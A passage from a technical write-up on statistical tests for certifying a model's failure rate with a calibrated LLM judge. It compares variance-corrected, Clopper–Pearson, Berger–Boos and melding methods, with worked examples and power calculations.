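The judge flags all five failures with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. When it does, the estimated TPR is 100% and its estimated variance is 1 × 0/5 = 0, which leaves only the variance of the judged sample in the formula. So α′ is 5%, the margin is 0.36 percentage points and c is 4.64%.

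A borderline model has a true flag rate of 0.05 × 90% = 4.5%. When the judge has flagged all five failures, this rate is below c, and the model passes about 76% of the time. If the judge misses even one, the estimated variance is large and c drops to about 2.5%, so the model almost never passes. The judge flags all five with probability 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so the overall probability of false certification is 0.59 × 0.76, or about 45%.

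Feng and colleagues write that their test automatically becomes more conservative when calibration data are scarce. Here it becomes less conservative, because the variance estimate is as unreliable as the TPR estimate. The theorem still holds, since 1/√5 is about 0.45 and a constant close to 1 would allow this excess.

A larger judged sample again increases false certification. The borderline model passes just under 10% of the time with 1,000 judged outputs and 59% of the time with unlimited judged outputs. A stricter significance level ζ helps little. Even with ζ at 0.1%, the model passes about 12% of the time with 10,000 judged outputs.

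More labelled failures help, but slowly. The table below keeps the other numbers fixed, and its last column uses a small adjustment explained in the next part.

| Failures in the calibration sample | Chance that the judge flags them all | False certification | False certification with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 12% | 1.6% |
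| 30 | 4% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 6% | 3.4% |

The harm from a false certificate depends on how far the TPR estimate is from the true value. When the true TPR is 90%, the estimate can overstate it by at most 10 percentage points. A model that fails 5.5% of the time then passes less than 5% of the time, even when the calibration set contains only five failures, so false certificates go to models only slightly over the threshold. A judge that catches 60% of failures flags all five less often, about 8% of the time, but when it does, even a model that fails 7% of the time will almost always pass.

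Too few labels of one kind can also produce obviously wrong results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) had only three labels for one of the two classes, and three of its four corrected rates came out negative. The five-failure case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong to the evaluator, who sees a narrow margin and a judge that caught every failure.

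### Adding one flagged and one unflagged output

Lee and colleagues add two imaginary outputs, one flagged and one unflagged, to each half of the calibration sample, which addresses this problem. This adjustment comes from a method by Lang and Reiczigel (2014). For a 95% interval, their method also adds about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the judged sample, and it slightly shifts the interval's center.

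The change to the calibration counts fixes the five-failure case. If the judge flags all five failures, the evaluator now computes TPR as 6/7, or 85.7%, with a sample size of seven. The estimated variance is no longer zero, α′ falls to 4.29% and the margin grows to 1.14 points, so c is 3.15%. A borderline model, whose flag rate is 4.5%, almost never passes. A model that fails 2% of the time still passes about 92% of the time, but one that fails 4% of the time hardly ever does.

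The adjustment still does not make the test exact. It moves each estimate towards 50%, which lowers a good judge's estimated TPR but raises its estimated FPR. The wider margin does not always make up for the higher FPR estimate.

In another example, the calibration sample has 200 failures and 200 acceptable outputs, the judged sample has 1,000 outputs, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of zero. This time the evaluator does not know the FPR and has to estimate it. Without the adjustment, the FPR estimate is correct, c is about 3.41%, and a borderline model passes about 4.5% of the time. With the adjustment, the imaginary flag among the acceptable outputs increases the FPR estimate to 1/202, or about 0.5%. This raises α′ by 0.45 percentage points but widens the margin by only 0.29, so c rises to 3.57% and the borderline model passes nearly 8% of the time.

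If an evaluator added imaginary outputs only to the failures, where they make the test more conservative, the estimated variance of the FPR estimate could still be zero, and the test would still rely on the normal approximation. Limiting the risk of false certification to ζ for every possible TPR and FPR requires a different test, based on exact binomial bounds.

### What the experiments tested

Feng and colleagues checked the risk of false certification on synthetic data and three real datasets. In the synthetic experiments, they set α at 25% and ζ at 0.05, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. They varied the model's true failure rate from 1% to 50%, drew new samples 1,000 times for each setting, and counted how often the test certified the model. They report that false certification stayed under control throughout. In another experiment, they fixed TPR at 95% and raised FPR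 from 5% to 75%, and report that the risk stayed below 5% even for the worst judges.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated risk of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. These experiments would therefore have revealed a risk far above 5%, but they could not reliably distinguish a risk of 5% from one of 6%.

A threshold of 25% also makes false certification easier to control. A calibration sample of 100 random outputs from a borderline model then includes about 25 failures. A judge with a TPR of 95% flags all 25 in more than a quarter of such samples, so the TPR variance is still often estimated as zero. But with an FPR of 5%, the variance from FPR is about three times as large as the variance from TPR, so the margin remains wide enough.

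The real datasets were Jigsaw and Hate Speech, two collections of online comments with human labels, and SafeRLHF, which contains responses from the language model Alpaca-7B that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. For the comments, the models under test were two small LLMs that classified each comment, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. Four LLMs with 7 to 70 billion parameters served as judges. Feng and colleagues again drew samples 1,000 times, and they report that the risk stayed at or below 5%. Their written description of these experiments gives no sample sizes.

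The thresholds in these experiments ran from 1% to 99%, but this range does not by itself show how the test performs at the strict limits safety work requires. Each model's failure rate was fixed, and the risk of false certification is greatest when the threshold equals that rate. One classifier, for example, was wrong on 41% of the Hate Speech comments. It has practically no chance of passing at a threshold of 1%, whether or not the test works well, so only its results at thresholds near 41% are informative about the risk.

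The paper also reports four single runs on Hate Speech with this classifier, each with 25 human labels. If the judged sample was large, their standard errors do not match the algorithm, as the following calculation shows.

| Failures flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | Reported standard error | Recalculated with n_J = 25 | Recalculated with n_J = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 9 of 17 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.085 |
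| 3 of 3 | 0 of 22 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.005 |
| 5 of 6 | 3 of 19 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.097 |
| 12 of 12 | 1 of 13 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.030 |

All four agree with a judged sample of 25, apart from rounding. Yet the observed flag rates, such as 44.7%, are not multiples of 1/25, so they must come from a larger sample. The calculation appears to have used the size of the calibration sample instead of n_J. The four decisions would have been the same with 10,000 judged outputs. But if the code behind the main experiments made the same substitution, the margins there were too wide, and the results make the test look safer than it is.

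The first run falsely certified the classifier, whose error rate of 41% was well above the 30% threshold. The judge flagged 9 of the 17 acceptable outputs in that run's calibration sample, compared with 4 of 54 in the other three samples combined, and the inflated FPR estimate raised c to 46%. The estimated TPR was 100% in three of the four runs, so an estimated TPR variance of zero is not rare with calibration samples this small.

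Lee and colleagues tested their adjusted confidence interval rather than a certification rule. They simulated a judge with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, using 1,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 100 failures and 100 non-failures. They ran 10,000 simulations at each failure rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. The 95% interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every failure rate.

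Coverage of this kind is only indirect evidence about false certification, because an interval can miss the true failure rate by lying entirely above it or entirely below it, and only an interval below it can lead to false certification. If the interval misses 5% of the time in total, an evaluator who certifies whenever its upper end is below α will falsely certify at most 5% of the time. The nominal rate is 2.5%, because a two-sided interval splits its permitted error equally between the two ends.

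Lee and colleagues also applied the interval to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 100 random splits of the data into judged and calibration samples, the 95% interval contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports similar results for 90% intervals based on the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In its simulations, the true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, the judge was right on 60% to 80% of outputs of each kind, and there were about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Over 1,000 repetitions, coverage was close to 90%, or higher when labels were few and the judge was poor. On Chatbot Arena data, the intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, and intervals that wide are rarely useful for certification.

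None of these experiments tests a borderline model with a failure rate near 1%. The threshold in Feng and colleagues' synthetic experiment is 25%, and the lowest nonzero failure rate is 5% in Lee and colleagues' simulation and 10% in the third paper's simulations. If a model fails 1% of the time, a random sample of 100 outputs contains one failure on average. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, in which case the evaluator can't estimate TPR.

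The nearest evidence is DiCiccio and colleagues' simulation of antibody surveys with a prevalence near 1%, in which delta-method intervals fell short of their nominal coverage. In calculations for a 1% threshold, a borderline model passes only about 1% of the time with 60 failures, 500 acceptable outputs, 10,000 judged outputs, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. It passes about 15% of the time with five failures and an FPR known to be zero.

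### Simulating the risk before an evaluation

The test depends on only three counts, so evaluators can write a short program to simulate it for their planned evaluation rather than rely on experiments with other sample sizes and thresholds.

1. **Fix the design.** Set α, ζ, n_J, n1 and n0, along with any adjustment to the counts. If people will label a random sample of m outputs, n1 is itself random, so the program should draw it anew in each trial from a binomial distribution with m outputs and probability α. The evaluator must also decide what happens if there are no failures or no acceptable outputs. The safe choice is to refuse certification.
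2. **Choose a grid of judges.** For example, let TPR run from 50% to 99.5% and FPR from 0% to 10%. The steps should be small near 100% for TPR and near 0% for FPR, where the estimated variance is most likely to be zero.
3. **Make the model borderline.** For each pair of rates, set the true flag rate to α·TPR + (1 − α)·FPR.
4. **Draw the three counts.** The number of flagged failures is binomial with n1 outputs and probability TPR, the number of flagged acceptable outputs is binomial with n0 outputs and probability FPR, and the number of flags in the judged sample is binomial with n_J outputs and the true flag rate.
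5. **Run the test.** The program estimates TPR and FPR from the simulated counts, computes c and records whether the model passes. It must not use the true rates at this stage, because the evaluator won't know them.
6. **Repeat and find the maximum.** With 100,000 trials per pair, the standard error of a 5% risk is 0.07 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model passes is the probability of false certification for that judge. The number to report is the highest one on the grid, since an average could hide a region where the test breaks down.

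The simulation can also show how much the risk of false certification depends on the calibration sample. For each simulated calibration sample, the program computes the binomial probability that the observed flag rate will be below c, instead of drawing the judged sample in step 4. The average of these probabilities is the overall risk, and their spread shows how often an evaluator would get a calibration sample that makes the risk high.

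For fixed n1 and n0, the evaluator can avoid random draws. The running example has 61 possible counts of flagged failures and 501 of flagged acceptable outputs, or 30,561 combinations. The program can weight the risk for each combination by its probability and add the results, which removes the simulation error.

If the highest risk on the grid exceeds ζ, the evaluator can plan to label more failures, add the imaginary outputs, or compute c at a stricter significance level, and then rerun the simulation. The evaluator must do all of this before anyone sees the judged results. A stricter level works when the excess is small, but the five-failure case shows that it can't compensate for a variance estimate of zero.

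The simulation assumes independent outputs, so an evaluator whose prompts come in families should simulate the families as well. The risk of false certification can also jump between neighboring grid points, because the counts are whole numbers and a tiny change in TPR or FPR can alter which of them lead to certification. With a fine grid, a serious problem is unlikely to go unnoticed, but the simulation does not prove that the risk stays below ζ for every judge.

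## Building a test with an exact finite-sample guarantee

The variance-corrected test can certify a borderline model far more than 5% of the time, because it relies on an estimated variance that may be much too small. An evaluator can avoid this by computing a confidence bound for each of the three unknown rates directly from the binomial distribution. The resulting test never exceeds its permitted risk of false certification, whatever the sample sizes, but it certifies fewer safe models.

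### Clopper–Pearson bounds

In the running example, the judge flagged 54 of the 60 failures in the calibration sample. A judge with a TPR of 85% would flag 54 or more about 18% of the time, so the data are compatible with a TPR that low. A judge with a TPR of 79.0% would do so 2% of the time, so 79.0% is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for TPR at an error level of 0.02.

In general, suppose the judge flags x of n outputs, and let X be a binomial count from n outputs with flag probability p. At error level e,

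- the lower bound is the value of p for which P(X ≥ x) = e;
- the upper bound is the value of p for which P(X ≤ x) = e.

*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) gives both bounds as quantiles of the beta distribution, which any spreadsheet can compute. The lower bound is the e quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper bound is the 1 − e quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The lower bound is 0 if the judge flags nothing, and the upper bound is 1 if it flags everything.

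Each bound is wrong with probability at most e at every sample size. The lower bound is wrong if it is above the true rate, which happens only when the count is so high that the true rate would produce a count at least that high with probability below e. All such counts together have probability below e. The same argument works for the upper bound, and neither bound uses a normal approximation.

The human-only test with no allowed failures is a special case. After 59 clean outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate at an error level of 0.05 is 4.95%, just under the 5% threshold.

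### A test made from three bounds

The evaluator divides the significance level ζ among the three rates. With ζ = 0.05, for example, the rate from the judged sample might get 0.01 and the judge's two error rates 0.02 each.

1. Compute the lower bounds for the judge's error rates from the calibration sample. For 54 flags among 60 failures, TPR_low is 79.0%. For 10 flags among 500 acceptable outputs, FPR_low is 0.93%.
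2. Put both into the formula for the converted threshold: α·TPR_low + (1 − α)·FPR_low = 0.05 × 79.0% + 0.95 × 0.93% = 4.83%.
3. Compute the upper bound for the flag rate R_J from the judged sample, at the 0.01 level.
4. Certify the model if this upper bound is below 4.83%.

With 10,000 judged outputs, the model passes if the judge flags at most 433 (4.33%). The variance-corrected test allows up to 529.

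The proof that false certification stays at or below ζ takes only a few lines. Suppose the model is unsafe, so R ≥ α, and suppose that TPR is at least as large as FPR. If all three bounds hold, then

upper bound for R_J ≥ R_J ≥ α·TPR + (1 − α)·FPR ≥ α·TPR_low + (1 − α)·FPR_low.

The middle inequality holds because the flag rate rises with the failure rate. The last one holds because the converted threshold increases in both TPR and FPR, so replacing them with lower bounds cannot increase it. The upper bound for R_J is therefore not below the limit, and the test does not certify the model. A false certification requires at least one of the three bounds to fail, which has probability at most 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05.

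The proof holds for any n1, n0 and n_J, including sample sizes for which the normal approximation is unreliable. For example, if the sample contains five failures and the judge flags all of them, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for TPR is only 45.7% at the 0.02 level. If the sample contains no failures, TPR_low is zero, and the evaluator doesn't need a special rule. The proof does assume that outputs are independent and that the judge behaves the same way on both samples.

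DiCiccio and colleagues describe the same idea for confidence intervals and call it projection. The projection interval contains every prevalence value consistent with three separate intervals, one for each observed proportion. They find the method simple but crude, because its intervals are usually too wide.

### What the guarantee costs

The estimated converted threshold in the example is 6.40%, so the exact test keeps a margin of 2.07 percentage points, compared with 1.10 for the variance-corrected test. Of the 2.07 points, 1.02 come from the lower bound for FPR, 0.55 from the lower bound for TPR and 0.50 from the judged sample.

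Most of the increase comes from adding the three margins. Independent errors rarely all go in the harmful direction at once, and the variance-corrected test accounts for this by adding variances before taking the square root. If it added its three margins instead, the total would be 1.70 points. Most of the rest of the increase comes from holding each bound in the exact test to an error level of 1% or 2% instead of 5%.

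The actual risk of false certification is therefore far below the guaranteed limit. If the judge's true rates are 90% and 2%, a borderline model passes the exact test only about 0.02% of the time, although the evaluator would accept 5%. This extra strictness also makes safe models less likely to pass. A model that fails 3% of the time passes the exact test about 28% of the time, compared with 84% under the variance-corrected test.

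Dividing ζ differently helps little. In the example, splitting it equally lowers the maximum number of flags the test allows by about one, and assigning 0.03 to the judged sample and 0.01 to each error rate lowers it by about seven. The split matters more when there are few failures. With five failures, all flagged, increasing the error level for TPR from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the lower bound on TPR from 45.7% to 52.5%.

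An evaluator can choose the split by guessing the judge's counts, perhaps from a pilot study, and computing the limit for several splits. They must choose it before running the judge on the calibration sample, because trying several splits on the real counts and keeping the best one would raise the risk above ζ. They can still choose it after people have labelled that sample, because the guarantee holds for every n1 and n0, and these numbers contain no information about the judge's mistakes.

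### A version that ignores false alarms

A simpler test sets FPR to zero. The flag rate is R·TPR + (1 − R)·FPR, and the second part can't be negative, so

R_J ≥ R·TPR, and therefore R ≤ R_J / TPR.

The evaluator certifies the model if the upper bound for R_J divided by the lower bound for TPR is below α. Only these two bounds can fail, so the evaluator can split ζ into 0.01 for the judged sample and 0.04 for TPR. In the running example, TPR_low is then 80.6%, so the upper bound for R_J must be below 0.05 × 80.6% = 4.03%, and the model passes with 357 flags or fewer.

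This version needs no human-labelled acceptable outputs because it counts every false alarm as a real failure. It also remains valid if TPR is lower than FPR, since the inequality R_J ≥ R·TPR always holds. However, frequent false alarms make it much harder for a safe model to pass. At an FPR of 2%, a model that never fails would still receive about 200 flags, more than half of the allowance.

Setting FPR to zero can improve the test when the judge almost never flags an acceptable output. If the judge had flagged none of the 500 acceptable outputs, FPR_low would be zero anyway, so assigning 0.02 of the error budget to that bound would not improve the test with three bounds. That test would allow 349 flags, while the simpler test would still allow 357.

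The simpler test also works when the evaluator knows the FPR is zero but has only five failures in the calibration sample, a case in which the variance-corrected test certified a borderline model about 45% of the time. If the judge flags all five, the simpler test allows 225 flags in 10,000. A borderline model would collect about 450, so it has almost no chance of passing. A model that fails 2% of the time still passes about 59% of the time.

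### Human review of every flagged output

If people check every output that the judge flags in the judged sample, they can count only confirmed failures. The probability that an output is a failure and the judge flags it is exactly R·TPR, so the number of confirmed failures is binomial with that probability. The test that ignores false alarms therefore applies, and FPR no longer reduces its power. The limit is still 357, but it applies to confirmed failures instead of flags.

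The following calculation compares the tests for a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The limits are for the counts in the running example. Each chance of certification is an average over the calibration samples the evaluator might have drawn.

| Test | Limit in 10,000 outputs | Model fails 2% | Model fails 3% | Model fails 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-corrected | 529 flags | over 99% | 84% | 37% |
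| Exact, three bounds | 433 flags | about 90% | about 28% | 1–2% |
| Exact, FPR set to zero | 357 flags | about 28% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Exact, with review of flags | 357 confirmed failures | over 99% | over 99% | about 49% |

With review, the exact test certifies safe models more often than the variance-corrected test does without review, because review removes the largest source of uncertainty in the example, the FPR. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* recommends the same design for antibody surveys. Its discussion notes that estimated prevalence is very sensitive to the false positive rate, and that giving everyone who tests positive an independent second test would eliminate almost all the false positives.

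The extra labelling is moderate. For a model that fails 3% of the time, the judge flags about 464 of the 10,000 outputs, of which about 270 are real failures. The reviewers can safely stop once the remaining labels can't change the decision. For example, if they have dismissed 107 of 464 flags as false alarms, at most 357 can be real failures, so the model passes. However, stopping the judge's grading early because the flag rate looks good requires a different kind of test.

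The evaluator should mix some unflagged outputs into the review and hide the judge's verdicts, because reviewers who know that the judge flagged every output may apply a different standard from the people who labelled the calibration sample. The evaluator must not add the confirmed failures to the calibration sample. The judge flagged all of them by construction, so they would push the estimated TPR towards 100% and make the test certify too easily.

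The TPR bound then becomes the main constraint. Even with unlimited judged outputs and a perfect review, the rate of confirmed failures would have to be below 4.03%. For a judge with a TPR of 90%, that means a failure rate below about 4.5%. Only more labelled failures in the calibration sample would bring the limit closer to 5%.

### Searching over the judge's possible error rates

An evaluator who can't review the flags can reduce the loss with a more elaborate exact test. This test uses the gap between the observed flag rate and the estimated converted threshold, instead of bounding the three rates separately. The p-value is the probability that a borderline model would produce a gap at least as favorable to the model as the one observed, so a small p-value is evidence that the model is safe.

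The p-value depends on the true TPR and FPR, which the evaluator doesn't know. Statisticians call these nuisance parameters because they affect the calculation but aren't of interest themselves. One safe solution is to compute the p-value for every possible pair and use the largest, which can't be smaller than the p-value for the true pair. But the largest may occur at a pair that the calibration data practically rule out, such as one with an FPR of 50%, and then the test has little power.

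DiCiccio and colleagues use the Santa Clara antibody survey to illustrate the problem. If 5% of the population would test positive, a cutoff for their test statistic is about four times as large as it is near the estimated rate of about 1.5%. Using the worst case over all conceivable rates would make the confidence interval extremely wide.

They therefore use a method by Berger and Boos, which searches only the plausible values. For an LLM judge it works like this.

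1. Choose a small probability γ in advance, such as 0.001.
2. Use the calibration sample to build a confidence region that contains the true TPR and FPR with probability at least 1 − γ. Two Clopper–Pearson intervals are enough.
3. Compute the p-value of a borderline model for each pair in the region and take the largest.
4. Add γ to it, and certify the model if the total is at most ζ.

Adding γ accounts for the possibility that the region misses the true pair, which happens with probability at most γ. If the region contains the true pair, a false certification requires the p-value at that pair to be at most ζ − γ, which happens with probability at most ζ − γ for a borderline model. These two bounds add up to ζ, so the probability of a false certification is at most ζ at any sample size.

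For the running example with γ = 0.001, a normal approximation to the p-values gives a highest passing flag rate of about 4.7%, compared with 4.33% for the test with three bounds and 5.29% for the variance-corrected test. The search still has to cover FPR values up to about 5%, where the calibration estimate would be much noisier than at 2%.

Repeating either exact test at many thresholds gives a confidence bound for the failure rate, as it does with the variance-corrected test. Statisticians call this test inversion, and for a single proportion it produces the Clopper–Pearson bounds.

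### How the exact methods performed in antibody surveys

DiCiccio and colleagues compared several methods on the Santa Clara survey. They also simulated new surveys using its sample sizes and estimated rates, and counted how often each method's nominal 95% interval contained the true prevalence.

| Method | 95% interval for prevalence | Average length compared with delta method | Coverage in simulation |
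|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.3% to 2.2% | – | 90.4% |
| Test inversion with simulated p-values | 0% to 2.1% | about the same | 95.1% |
| Berger–Boos, γ = 0.01 | 0% to 2.6% | 40% longer | 99.8% |
| Berger–Boos, γ = 0.001 | 0% to 2.7% | 45% longer | 99.8% |
| Projection from three intervals | 0.1% to 2.8% | 46% longer | 100.0% |

The second row shows an approximate method. For each hypothetical prevalence, the method estimates the nuisance parameters assuming that prevalence is correct, then simulates the test statistic only at those estimates. Its coverage was close to 95%, with almost no increase in interval length, but nothing guarantees this coverage for other sample sizes or error rates.

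Certification depends only on the upper end of the interval, which must lie below the threshold. The Berger–Boos method lowered the upper end from 2.8% to 2.6% at best. This is a small gain for a much longer calculation, so an evaluator with similar data might reasonably prefer the three bounds. A smaller γ made the intervals longer because the search covered more extreme values. At γ = 0.0001, they were 53% longer than the delta-method intervals.

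*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* analyzes slightly different data from the same survey. It builds a 99.9% interval for each of the three proportions, then takes the largest p-value over all combinations of values in those intervals that match a given prevalence. It compares this p-value with 0.047 instead of 0.05 because there is up to a 0.003 chance that at least one of the three intervals misses its true value. Computing one confidence interval takes about half a minute on a desktop computer.

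The paper's results suggest that requiring exactness widens the interval mainly when calibration data are scarce. With 371 known negative samples to estimate the false positive rate, the upper end of the interval was 2.06% for the exact method and 1.93% for a bootstrap. When the survey team extended the negative samples to 3,324, the upper ends were 1.87% and 1.84%. In the simulations, the methods' coverage also became more similar with more negative samples. At a prevalence of 1.2% and a specificity of 99.6%, with 371 negative samples, the exact intervals contained the true value 98.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the delta method and 89.8% for the bootstrap. With 3,324 negative samples, the three figures were 97.2%, 94.4% and 95.4%.

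One result in the paper is hard to reconcile with an exact guarantee. With 3,324 negative samples and a test that never gives false positives, the exact intervals contained the true prevalence in only 93.2% of 1,000 simulations. If the real coverage were 95%, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time, although it is less surprising given that it was the lowest of a dozen settings. Coverage probably fell short partly because the software evaluates the p-value only at selected points and estimates it from 500 simulated datasets at each. The paper's guarantee explicitly ignores these numerical errors.

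DiCiccio and colleagues partly solve this problem. They divide the confidence region into small rectangles and calculate an upper limit for the p-value in each, so the p-value at a pair of rates between grid points can't exceed the reported maximum. In their example, the correction lengthened the intervals by only about 4%. An implementation of the Berger–Boos test should include such a correction. The test with three bounds doesn't need one, because it requires no search.

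### Combining the bounds without adding them up

Bayer and colleagues take an intermediate approach, called melding. Melding uses the whole beta distribution behind each Clopper–Pearson bound, rather than the bound alone, and combines the distributions by simulation. In the running example, the evaluator would repeatedly draw R_J from the distribution for its upper bound, and TPR from Beta(54, 7) and FPR from Beta(10, 491), the distributions for their lower bounds. The model passes if, in at least 95% of draws, the drawn R_J is below the converted threshold computed from the drawn TPR and FPR.

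Unfavorable draws for all three rates rarely coincide, so melding avoids most of the loss from adding margins. It allows about 530 flags in the example, almost the same as the variance-corrected test, but it still works when the judge flags five out of five failures. Melding then draws the TPR from Beta(5, 1), and 5% of those draws are below 55%, so the test accounts for the possibility that the TPR may be low.

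However, no one has proved that melding is valid for this problem. Bayer and colleagues tested it in 10,000 simulated surveys for each of several settings, with 100 people surveyed, 60 samples to estimate sensitivity and 300 to estimate specificity. At prevalences between 0.5% and 2%, the 95% intervals contained the true prevalence about 95% of the time or more. They conclude that the method appears to guarantee coverage, but their surveys were a hundredth of the size of the judged sample in the example. An evaluator who wants to use melding should therefore simulate its risk first, as with the variance-corrected test.

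### A guarantee about the calibration sample

The test with three bounds can also limit the risk of false certification for all but a stated fraction of calibration samples, rather than only on average across them.

Suppose both lower bounds hold for the calibration sample. An unsafe model's true flag rate is then at least α·TPR_low + (1 − α)·FPR_low, so the test can certify the model only if the upper bound for R_J fails. Given the calibration sample, this happens with probability at most 1%. Both lower bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.96, so there is at least a 96% chance of drawing a calibration sample for which the risk of certifying an unsafe model is at most 1%.

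The evaluator can adjust both figures. If an auditor wants the conditional risk to be at most 5% for at least 95% of calibration samples, the evaluator needs an error level of 0.05 for the judged sample and 0.025 for each of the judge's error rates. In the running example, this raises the limit by 20 flags, to 453. The average risk over all calibration samples could then be almost 10%, so the auditor should decide beforehand which of the two risks the certificate is meant to limit.

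This guarantee helps an evaluator who tests several versions of a model with the same calibration sample, because one lucky draw of that sample makes both lower bounds hold for every version. The variance-corrected test lacks this guarantee, because Feng and colleagues provide no way to limit the fraction of unlucky calibration samples in advance.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a guarantee of this form for an LLM judge that can withhold its verdict when it is uncertain. It uses a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound to limit the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data. The guarantee applies to an uncertainty cutoff fixed in advance, but the procedure searches many cutoffs on the same calibration data and picks the one that lets the judge answer most often. The paper therefore also reports a stricter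 version that divides δ by the number of combinations searched. An evaluator who compares several splits of ζ after seeing the judge's counts faces the same problem and would need the same correction.

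## Planning the calibration sample and deciding whether the judge helps

Before collecting labels, an evaluator needs to know how many human labels the test will take and whether the judge will save any compared with the human-only test. Feng and colleagues derive formulas that answer both questions for the variance-corrected test. The formulas rely on the normal approximation, so they are good enough for planning but don't provide a guarantee.

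### The power formula

A model with failure rate R passes with probability

power ≈ Φ( [(TPR − FPR)(α − R) − 1.645·√V] / √V_R ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. V is the variance used for the rejection threshold, and V_R is the same sum with the model's flag rate in place of α′ in the first term. (TPR − FPR)(α − R) is the distance between the converted threshold and the model's flag rate, so the model is very likely to pass when this distance is much larger than the margin. Theorem 5.2 gives the probability of missed certification, which is one minus this power, with an error term that shrinks as all three samples grow.

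The running example has 60 failures, 500 acceptable outputs, 10,000 judged outputs, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. With these numbers, the formula gives 84% for a model that fails 3% of the time. Changing one number at a time shows where extra effort helps.

| Change to the running example | Power at a 3% failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 20,000 judged outputs | 86% |
| 120 failures in the calibration sample | 85% |
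| 1,000 acceptable outputs in the calibration sample | 96% |
| TPR of 95% | 88% |
| FPR of 1% | 97% |

Halving the judge's false alarms helps much more than halving its misses. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited judged outputs, power increases with TPR when TPR is above one half and decreases with FPR when FPR is below one half.

As n_J grows, the judged sample's share of the variance disappears and the power approaches

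Φ( (TPR − FPR)(α − R)/√V_cal − 1.645 ),

where V_cal is the calibration variance, the last two terms of V. In the example the limit is 88% at a failure rate of 3%. Only models that fail at most 3.2% of the time can pass with 80% power, however many outputs the judge grades.

The known-rates test has no such limit, because its V_cal is zero. Theorem 5.3 concerns the resulting gap in power, which comes from estimating TPR and FPR and can be reduced only with more human labels. With 10,000 judged outputs, the variance-corrected test would need a calibration sample about 11.5 times as large, with 690 failures and 5,750 acceptable outputs, to reach 90% power at a failure rate of 4%.

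### When the judge beats the human-only test

Suppose people label n outputs. If they use the labels to estimate the failure rate directly, the estimate has variance R(1 − R)/n. If they calibrate a judge that grades unlimited outputs, the variance is V_cal/(TPR − FPR)². Both tests have to detect the same difference, α − R, so the one with the smaller variance has more power. The judge therefore helps if

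(TPR − FPR)² > n/(R(1 − R)) · [α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n1 + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n0].

This version shows the effect of an unlucky calibration sample. Suppose people label 500 random outputs from a borderline model at α = 5%. The judge from the running example helps only if at least six of the 500 are failures. With fewer, TPR is so uncertain that the evaluator would do better without the judge.

In a large random sample, n1 is about R·n and n0 about (1 − R)·n. The sample size then cancels, which gives Theorem 5.4:

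(TPR − FPR)² > [α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / (R(1 − R)).

For rare failures near the threshold the condition becomes much simpler. Set R equal to α, treat 1 − α and 1 − FPR as 1, and ignore FPR where it is subtracted from TPR. What remains is TPR² > TPR(1 − TPR) + FPR/α, or

FPR < α·TPR(2·TPR − 1).

The permitted FPR is proportional to α because nearly all outputs are acceptable and can trigger false alarms, while only a share α are failures that the judge has to detect. Under the rule, a judge that misses half or more of the failures can't help, even if it never raises a false alarm. The full condition gives slightly lower limits than the rule.

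| TPR | Highest useful FPR at α = 5% | Highest useful FPR at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 70% | 1.3% | 0.27% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 0.47% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 0.71% |
| 100% | 4.8% | 0.99% |

At α = 5%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% gives a test with about 1.45 times the variance of the human-only test, even with unlimited judged outputs, so an evaluator using it would need 45% more human labels than one without a judge. With an FPR of 2%, the variance ratio is 0.63.

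These limits apply to a model close to the threshold. Developers usually hope to certify a safer model, and the judge must then be more accurate to be useful. For a TPR of 90% and α = 5%, the highest useful FPR is 3.4% for a borderline model, 2.6% at a failure rate of 4%, 1.7% at 3% and 0.5% at 2%. A random sample from a safer model contains fewer failures from which to estimate TPR, but the test still weights the error in TPR by α. The human-only test also becomes more precise, because R(1 − R) shrinks.

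Feng and colleagues add that a higher α also requires a better judge. Their comparison holds the failure rate fixed, and even then the claim depends on which of the judge's error rates is harder to estimate. If the threshold and the failure rate fall together, the judge's FPR must fall too.

In small samples, Theorem 5.4 somewhat understates how much the judge helps, because its proof overstates the power of the human-only test. The proof computes that test's margin from R(1 − R), but the test itself uses α(1 − α), which is larger for a safe model. With 200 labels, α = 5% and a failure rate of 2%, the human-only test has 92% power according to the proof's expression, 68% with the margin the test actually uses, and 63% according to an exact binomial calculation. The difference matters less as the number of labels grows.

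Lee and colleagues reach an equivalent condition by comparing the variances of two estimates. For a judge that is right with the same probability q on failures and acceptable outputs, and with many labels, the judge helps when the failure rate lies within

1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)).

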